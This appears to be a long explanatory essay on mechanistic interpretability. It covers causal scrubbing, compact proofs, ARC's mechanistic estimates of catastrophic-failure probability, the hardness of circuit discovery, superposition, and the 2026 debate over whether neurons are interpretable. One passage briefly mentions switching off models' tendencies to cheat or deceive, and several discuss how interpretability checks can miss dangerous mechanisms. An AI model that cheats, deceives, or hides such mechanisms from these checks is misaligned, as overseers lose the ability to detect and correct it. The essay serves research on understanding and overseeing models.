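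The coset explanation was incomplete as well. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on the same task and tested explanations with compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. The coset explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network, although all of them were almost perfect, because it allowed we​ight settings that would not work. The matrix explanation did not specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and the researchers could not get a useful guarantee from it either.

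Wu and colleagues found that each earlier team had correctly described part of the structure. The matrices move a small set of points among themselves. In one common case these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, which change places just as the five objects do. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points. This arrangement produces both the matrix patterns and the cosets. It also explains why networks learn some kinds of matrices much more often than others of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The kinds learned more often need fewer points and therefore fewer neurons, for example 25 instead of 100.

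Using the new explanation, Wu and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For most of the others, they could guarantee nothing. On inspection, many of these networks departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking neurons for some pairs of points. Wu and colleagues therefore claimed to understand only about half of their networks. An explanation can still be true when the proof fails, since the researchers may have turned it into a proof badly. But the interventions were weaker evidence than they had seemed. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, the results still seemed to support it.

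### Extracting programs automatically

In all these cases, people studied the weights by hand for a long time and drew on a well-developed branch of mathematics. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process for recurrent networks, which are simpler. These networks read a list one item at a time and update a set of values, the hidden state, that serves as their memory.

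Their method first searches for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly, then rewrites its weights in a simpler but equivalent form. Next, it looks for patterns in the hidden states. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two binary digits, which turned out to be the digit to output and the digit to carry. Once every cluster is labelled this way, the network's behaviour can be written as a table of which state follows which. The method then searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table and writes that formula as Python code.

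The program extracted for binary addition was the ripple-carry adder, a standard design in computer hardware. The researchers used a program checker to prove that it correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof is about the extracted program, and would apply to the network only if the network kept following the same rules on inputs much longer than those the researchers tried.

The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had discarded tasks that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the other 30 failed during extraction. In some of these, the clusters were slightly too noisy and the table contained a few errors. In others, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stored information in continuous quantities that did not form clusters. The method also succeeded on addition in base 2 but failed in every base from 3 to 7.

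A correct program can still be hard to understand. Given a network trained to add up the last five numbers in a list, the method without its simplifying steps produced code full of unexplained constants, with lines such as next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480. With those steps, it produced code that stores the last five numbers and adds them, and only this version would help an engineer.

Transformers are harder to convert because their internal values are continuous and have many dimensions. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a "Discrete Transformer" built for the purpose. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked with small ordinary transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a family of programming languages whose basic operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The researchers showed that they can translate a network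 into a RASP program with exactly the same behaviour if one normalising step can be simplified.

The exact translation is usually useless to a reader. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed every part that made little difference to the output, which left three lines. The short program computes each letter's share of the string and chooses the letter with the largest. In another case, they recovered a method for copying a string in which no letter repeats. The network records which letter came before each position, finds where the current letter occurred earlier, and outputs the letter that followed it.

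Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the short program matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. They trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The best networks for eight algorithmic tasks still worked on the longer strings, and the researchers decompiled all of them. They also decompiled 9 of the 14 networks that worked on longer strings from simple artificial languages, but none of the networks that failed on longer strings. Their explanation is that such networks rely on tangled rules of thumb, for which no short program exists.

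If so, a better decompiler would not help with those networks, because they contain no simple algorithm. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model probably can't be written as a simple program, because its training data are so varied, but that it might contain simple programs for particular tasks. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) supports the second possibility. It reports that code can replace a substantial fraction of the attention patterns in language models without greatly changing their behaviour. An attention pattern determines which earlier words a component draws on, so the code does not cover what the rest of the network does with that information.

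### How the explanations score

The table applies the five tests from the previous section to the four most complete cases.

| Case | Coverage | Faithfulness | Compression | Prediction in new conditions | Grasp by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 95% of the variance in the scores; neurons explained only in pizza networks | Strong, checked at several layers | One formula for 12,769 sums | Correct about the effects of ablation | Good |
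| Group multiplication (Wu and colleagues) | About half of the networks | Strong where the proof works | Proof takes a third of the time of a full check | Little tested | Needs specialist mathematics |
| Recurrent networks (Michaud and colleagues) | 32 of 62 tasks | Strong, since the code comes from the network's own states | Often a few lines | Proved for one program, not for its network | Good after simplification |
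| Small transformers (Huang and colleagues) | 17 of the 22 networks that coped with longer strings | At least 90% agreement | Up to millions of lines reduced to three | Holds at three times the training length | Mostly good |

The evidence is thinnest for the prediction test. The addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs and its designers could try them all, so there are no unfamiliar inputs to test it on. The best available check was to damage the network and see whether it failed as expected. Huang and colleagues compared their programs with the networks on long strings, but they had used strings of the same lengths when simplifying the programs.

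The 90% threshold would also be too low for the known-algorithm condition, which requires high precision. It is reasonable for what Huang and colleagues were asking, which was whether networks contain simple algorithms at all.

By the standard of ordinary software, the addition network comes closest to being a known algorithm. An engineer could say what its main parts do, predict the effect of removing one, and write a replacement. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Stander and colleagues listed the advantages of working with their own small networks: they could examine every possible input, the task had a single right answer, and mathematicians had studied it thoroughly. Designers of language models have none of these.

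## How can one show that an explanation leaves nothing out?

Researchers usually test an explanation by removing the parts of the network it names and checking whether performance falls. A fall shows that those parts matter, but it doesn't rule out that other parts matter too. In the dispute over group multiplication, interventions seemed to support an explanation that could not be true. Stricter tests differ mainly in how they treat whatever an explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing scrambles it, compact proofs assume it does as much damage as possible, and heuristic estimates assume it has no structure.

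### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed the scrambling test. The researcher makes every change to the network that should make no difference if the explanation is complete. This first requires two diagrams. One divides the network into components and shows which feeds into which. The other shows the steps of the supposed algorithm, and the researcher matches each step to a component. Any component without a match should be irrelevant.

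Suppose that a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D combines the two results. Component C and the third number should not matter. The test then goes as follows:

1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. For each component in the explanation, pick at random another input on which its step would give the same result. The first number in (8, 0, 4) is also above 3, so A's activation on that input can replace its activation on (5, 6, 7).
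3. For each component that should be irrelevant, such as C, use its activation on a random input.
4. Apply the same rules to whatever feeds into each component, all the way back to the inputs. A single run may then mix activations from dozens of inputs.
5. Repeat this many times and compare the average performance with that of the untouched network.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind but is not balanced, because its third character has no opening bracket left to match. An earlier analysis suggested that some of the network's attention heads (separate units of attention) compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, while another checks that no bracket closes too early. Redwood scored explanations on a scale where 100% is the original network's performance and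 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. An explanation with a detailed account of how the network compares the numbers recovered 88%. One with a detailed account of the check for early closing recovered 84%, and one with both recovered 72%. More specific explanations permit more replacements, so each added detail could introduce an error that lowers the score.

The second case was induction, a simple form of pattern completion in language models. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the latest word is "Harry", induction predicts "Potter". On the standard account, this works like the string-copying method that Huang and colleagues recovered. One attention head records each word's predecessor, and a head in the next layer looks up the match. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of the performance. A revised account, in which the second head matches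 three consecutive tokens instead of one and information travels along several additional paths, recovered 86%.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what such percentages meant. An explanation that scores 86% could be missing only minor details or something essential. He came to see the project mainly as a negative result about interpretability, and his team stopped working on interpretability a few months later. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model. He suspected that few others adopted causal scrubbing partly because it made their explanations look bad. However, another researcher reported in the same discussion that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

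A perfect score would not prove that an explanation is complete, because the test takes its replacements from a dataset. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a component detects. The test can also miss components that suppress a rule of thumb in cases where the rule fails. In a dataset where the rule always works, those components only hurt performance, so leaving them out of the explanation doesn't lower its score. If a network behaves dangerously only on inputs that the dataset lacks, an explanation could omit the components responsible and still score 100%.

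*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. In causal abstraction experiments, researchers also make replacements that should change the output, and check that it changes as the explanation implies. This catches some errors that causal scrubbing misses, but it too depends on the inputs that the researchers choose.

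### Compact proofs

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove lower bounds on networks' accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and later checked the method on 604 more that took lists of various lengths. The 151 networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

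All of them work in much the same way. Attention gives each number in the list a weight, and the network copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. The weight is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, so a 30 gets over 200,000 times the weight of a 20. Lists like 39, 39, 39, 40 are difficult because the 40 gets only about 53% of the total weight.

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16,777,216 possible lists. This gives the exact accuracy without using any explanation, but adding a fifth number to the list would multiply the computation by about 80. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues used the findings that the order of the numbers hardly matters and that the network consists of a few separable paths. They could then check only lists with at most three different numbers and infer a minimum accuracy for the rest. A fifth number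 would multiply the computation for this proof by about 1.6. Even shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation, including the fact that attention to a number grows steadily with its size.

The researchers compared 102 such strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for four of them. "Unexplained dimensions" is their measure of how much the proof has to treat as unknown.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
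|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | About 140 trillion | About 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | About 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | About 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | About 2 million | About 8,000 | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee weakens quickly for proofs that use even less computation, although the networks are just as accurate. A proof has to assume the worst-case values for everything it doesn't account for. This is why Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding, and that more faithful explanations seemed to give tighter guarantees.

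They named the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors". Even the best description researchers can give of a component leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. Suppose a hundred such remainders can each push a result up or down by 1. If their directions are unrelated, the total will usually be around 10, but a proof without information about their directions must allow for 100. Later components can magnify the error. In these networks, the main pattern in the attention weights was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, and the remainders still spoiled the shortest proofs. Yip and colleagues ran into the same problem in modular addition.

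Language models have many more layers, so the errors have many more places to build up. Yip and colleagues and Wu and colleagues each later applied the approach to networks about as small as these. A guarantee also needs a formal statement of what it guarantees. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to formalise, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmless answer.

### Estimates without sampling

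The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, gives up the guarantee. For the hundred small errors, its researchers would accept an estimate of about 10 unless somebody gave a reason to think that the errors tend to go in the same direction. This kind of argument is called a heuristic explanation. It is weaker than a proof because a later argument can overturn it, but it can tolerate unexplained noise.

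The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes what such an explanation is for. Suppose developers want to know how often a model would do something catastrophic, and a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. They would have to run the model about 10¹⁸ times to observe even one case. If they knew from the model's structure that the conditions were independent, they could estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results. But if one hidden cause could produce all three conditions together, the true risk might be a trillion times higher, so a complete explanation would have to mention that cause.

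The center calls an estimate mechanistic if an algorithm deduces it from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that allows a mechanistic estimate at least as good as random sampling for the same amount of computing. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimate should satisfy

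(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

which is the error that sampling would typically give. With ε = 0.01, the time allowed is 10,000 runs. An explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer, so the full version of the principle requires good estimates for a range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

This gives a test of completeness. Suppose an explanation implies that a network's average output is 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Someone who takes 10,000 samples will notice the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, some structure in the network must produce it, and the explanation has left that structure out. An explanation that gives a less accurate estimate than sampling is therefore incomplete, even if nobody knows what is missing.

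Even very small networks fail this test. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes a collection of them, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, that the center released in January 2026. The center's researchers have worked most on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The simplest of these has 10 weights and handles two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the network multiplies each number by its own constant and subtracts one result from the other. In four regions, the constants guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the constants are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost the same. From this the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured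 rate.

They also have a stricter standard, surprise accounting, which measures an explanation's surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin toss. The total includes every fact the explanation relies on that could have been otherwise, plus any unexplained accuracy. For the 10-weight network, the total was 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the four safe regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. The researchers consider a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing its weights, and they thought 40 bits plausibly met this standard. In a deeper network, the number of regions grows exponentially, and explaining them one by one would involve far more surprise than the weights could account for.

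The largest network that the researchers think they more or less understand has 32 weights and handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The next one they studied closely has 432 weights and handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others compute the largest number with some other position left out. These values are useful because leaving a number out of a list changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are more densely connected, and the researchers could not turn their partial account into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Outsiders have since proposed fuller descriptions, but these are based partly on observing the network's activity rather than on deductions from its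 weights.

The researchers used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, and it reached 99% accuracy. Soares counts being able to build a better version by hand as a sign of deep understanding. But the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one, so they know an algorithm for the task but not the one that training found. The Alignment Research Center says that language models can easily do the tasks in its collection, and that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

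The Alignment Research Center has had more success with untrained networks. Its May 2026 paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, presents an algorithm for networks with several layers of neurons and random weights. The algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer would change it, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also estimated some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with errors under 30%.

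The method works because random weights produce activations close to a simple bell-curve distribution. Training creates specific departures from that distribution, and an estimator for trained networks would need information about which ones to track. The researchers hope to collect this information during training, as the structure forms. Even for untrained networks, these methods break down as depth increases, according to AIcrowd, which ran a contest with the center to improve on them.

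Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that a stronger form of the principle is false. They had conjectured that a mechanistic estimate can always beat sampling by at least a modest (logarithmic) factor. They found methods that do so for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model found and proved a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle remains open because it requires only that a mechanistic estimate match sampling.

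*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to use such estimates. Developers would calculate a model's probability of catastrophic failure from its structure and then train the model to lower that probability. People would not need to understand the explanation at any stage, and the center expects that it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to them. If the programme succeeded, an explanation could have complete coverage and still fail the test of whether people can grasp it. It might make a system safer, but Yudkowsky's builders could not use it to follow the system's thoughts.

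### Criteria from the philosophy of science

Scientists in other fields also choose between theories without being able to prove any of them complete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect the qualities that philosophers have thought should guide this choice and define many of them mathematically. Fruitfulness, for example, is the probability that an explanation gives to data its authors did not have when they devised it. Another quality, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation E has it if no small change would increase

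log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. Suppose that both terms are in bits, and that a researcher adds an exception to an explanation to deal with some awkward cases. If the exception takes 10 bits to state and improves the fit by 3, it is an excuse. If it improves the fit by 50, the original explanation had left out something real. Surprise accounting follows a similar logic.

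Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that compact proofs are promising because they take many of these qualities into account. They think interpretability methods in general neglect simplicity, as well as explanations that connect separate observations or appeal to general laws of neural networks. Their framework is for choosing between two explanations, and the better one could still be incomplete. They also accept Karl Popper's view that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it.

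### Rival explanations and hard searches

A network may not have a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions of true-or-false inputs and listed every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match one network's activity.

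A single neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high means "true", the neuron computes AND. If low means "true", its output is true whenever at least one input is, so it computes OR. Both descriptions are accurate and differ only in notation. Other competing explanations predict different behaviour on a new input or after an intervention, and an experiment can decide between those. People who monitor an AI need to settle only the disagreements about its behaviour, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that the ability to predict and control a network may be a sufficient standard. Their results do more to undermine the claim that an explanation must be right because it passed the usual tests.

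There may also be networks with no short explanation. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that we should not expect networks with arbitrary weights to have short algorithmic descriptions. Trained weights are far from arbitrary, so this does not settle whether trained networks have such descriptions. The Alignment Research Center's computational no-coincidence conjecture is more hopeful. It holds, roughly, that when a computation has a property that would be an astonishing coincidence in a random one, there is usually a short reason that a computer can check. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a class of random neural networks as a setting for studying the conjecture.

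Even if a good explanation exists, finding it may take too long. A network of only 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, any of which might be the circuit responsible for a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case, meaning that, on standard assumptions, no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Many versions stay hard even if an approximate answer will do, but the paper also identifies more modest questions that a computer can answer efficiently.

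These results rule out a tool that is guaranteed to find the best circuit in every network, but they do not show that the networks people train are among the hard cases. Finding the best weights for a small network is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent still trains enormous networks well. Software for solving logical puzzles routinely handles problems with millions of variables, although the general problem is a standard example of an intractable one. A useful circuit also doesn't have to be the smallest one.

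Researchers can test a candidate circuit regardless of how they found it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, for instance, applies statistical tests to six published circuits to see how well each preserves the model's behaviour and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Worst-case hardness matters more when a search finds nothing. A fast method that works on most networks may miss a circuit in the one being studied, so developers who search for a dangerous mechanism and don't find one cannot conclude that the network has none.

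## Does superposition make networks unreadable?

For years, most researchers thought neurons were bad units to use when searching a network for a mechanism, although they are the obvious choice. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014, a single neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they seem to have several unrelated meanings. If most neurons are like this, we can learn little about what a network is doing from knowing that one of them is active.

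The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed how this works in networks small enough to understand completely.

### Five features in two dimensions

The input to their network is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Most of the numbers are zero because few features are active at once. The network has to compress the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then rebuild it:

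output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns. Each column is an arrow in *m* dimensions that represents one feature. Multiplying *x* by W adds up the arrows of the active features to give a point. Multiplying that point by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far the point lies along each feature's arrow. The network then adds a constant *b*, called the bias, to every measurement, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

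With five features and two dimensions, the arrows can spread out like the spokes of a wheel, 72 degrees apart. Suppose each arrow has length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Each feature's measurement is then the cosine of the angle between its arrow and feature 1's. The measurement is 1 for feature 1, but it is also 0.31 for each of its neighbours, features 2 and 5, which are absent. Features 3 and 4 are 144 degrees away, so their measurements are −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero. A bias of −0.31 also removes the false readings for features 2 and 5.

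| Active features | Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measurement | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | Measurement | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Measurement | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | Output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias also lowers the reading for feature 1 to 0.69. The network can correct this with arrows about 20% longer and a bias of −0.45.

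The last two rows show the errors that overlap can cause. Features 1 and 3 reduce each other's measurements to 0.19, and the bias removes what is left. Feature 2 lies between them and picks up 0.31 from each. The network's output therefore includes feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the features that are present. Neighbouring features, such as 1 and 2, don't cause this problem, so the network fails on five of the ten possible pairs.

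The scheme is still worthwhile if the features are rare. If each one is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, one of the five bad pairs will occur on about 5 inputs in 10,000. A network that gave features 1 and 2 a dimension each and ignored the rest would fail to represent an active feature on about 300 inputs in 10,000. But if every feature were active half the time, half of all inputs would contain three or more active features. The five-spoke network would then have an average squared error of about 1.5, compared with 0.75 for a network that stored two features and output ½ for each of the others.

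Elhage and colleagues found the same tradeoff in trained networks. When the features were always active, their network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When the features became rarer, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. In such a pair, when only one feature is active, the other's measurement is −1, which ReLU changes to 0, so the two interfere only when both are active. When the features were rarer still, the network stored all five in a pentagon.

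Larger networks have more room for this. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine between two arrows chosen at random is typically about 0.01 in size, so 100 active features would disturb the reading of another by only about 0.1. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the relevant conditions as a chain of inequalities, where ≪ means "far fewer than":

active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ patterns of active features

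The number of possible patterns grows very quickly. With 1,000 features and at most three active at once, there are about 167 million.

*Toy Models of Superposition* used artificial data, and real features differ greatly in how common they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But gradient descent follows only the loss, so it creates no pressure to give a dangerous feature a clean direction if that feature seldom affected the loss during training.

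The pentagon also shows how superposition produces polysemantic units. The first of its two stored numbers is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. Someone who studied that number alone would find that it responds to all five features. The network as a whole is still easy to understand, because anyone who knows the five directions can predict its output for every input, including its mistake when features 1 and 3 occur together. Superposition makes a network hard to read one neuron at a time, but the network can still have an algorithm that people can learn.

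A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose two neurons represent only two features. The first feature raises both neurons' activations, while the second raises one and lowers the other. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there is enough room for both and they don't interfere. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a network has run out of room for its features.

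In a real network, nobody knows in advance which directions represent features. Many researchers therefore stopped analyzing individual neurons and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find features in the first network's activations.

### Cammarata's challenge

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that this detour had been mostly unnecessary. He had helped create the view he was attacking when he wrote *Zoom In* (2020) with Chris Olah and others. The paper used the cat and car neuron as an example of unrelated things sharing a neuron.

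Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's face comes to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Almost any two things have something in common, so cats and cars alone would be weak evidence for the V shape. But the V shape also accounts for these further cases, which "cats or cars" cannot do.

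HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This is a weaker claim than calling the neuron a pure V detector, but the combination of cats and cars no longer looks arbitrary.

*Zoom In* also showed a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. The researchers thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

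Cammarata's most informative experiment was retraining InceptionV1. Researchers who first studied its last layer could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same, but made changes to the architecture that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the most confusing. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to cars in general, where a larger version had several neurons for particular kinds of car.

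This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, but it may not carry over to language models, which have to handle a much wider range of subjects than an image classifier.

Cammarata proposes that most of the apparent mixtures in language models come from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins responding to something closely related to what it already detects, and then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last patterns look unrelated unless one knows the steps between them. In another model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When he translated the Bengali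 and decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words there too.

### What the percentages count

Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one of the two directions in which a neuron can respond. Neurons in many current language models multiply two weighted sums, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two poles can have different meanings, so a neuron with one job at each pole may have two jobs in total. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles vary independently, only about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

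News reports contrasted the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023. That project studied GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. It used one language model to write an explanation of each neuron and another to predict the neuron's activations, word by word, from that explanation. By the project's most generous measure, the predictions were good enough for 1.7% of neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the debate in *I Can See Everything* (2026), concluded that the two figures are not comparable. They differ in model, unit, tools and criterion. A neuron can have one main job that people recognise even if nobody can describe that job precisely enough to predict the neuron's activation at every word.

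Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This comparison is fairer because the model is the same. The sampling error is about four percentage points in either direction, far less than the difference from 1.7%. But the criterion still differs, so nobody can tell from these two numbers how much of the improvement is due to better tools.

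The answer also depends heavily on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata's example is a *Titanic* neuron that responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks the exact percentage matters little, and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

In a companion paper released on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model passes each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each pass through the model, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the network use its output, and grouped these uses into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode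 or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

They also used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model that read the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
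- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy, since random text rarely has anything to do with Colorado. The second is harder and more like the 2023 method, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons do instead of what activates them. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers read. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds the name "John" in both cases, although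 it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

### The replies

Some reactions to Cammarata's essay were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, described how developers who completely understood a model might switch off its tendencies to cheat or deceive. He added that Cammarata might be wrong about the result or about what it means.

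Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought that Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely, and that several of Cammarata's examples still looked polysemantic. The loose definition is a serious problem when it allows chains of association, because if "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job, a determined reader could find a path between almost any two things. Cammarata can answer that he watched such neurons grow during training, which is evidence for the path that doesn't depend on the reader's ingenuity.

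Nanda also doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, and thought a full understanding would have to explain how neurons connect to form circuits. Even harmless features might be dangerous in combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. The companion paper has since weakened Potts's criticism somewhat, but not Hilton's, because it describes individual neurons and does not claim to explain a whole model.

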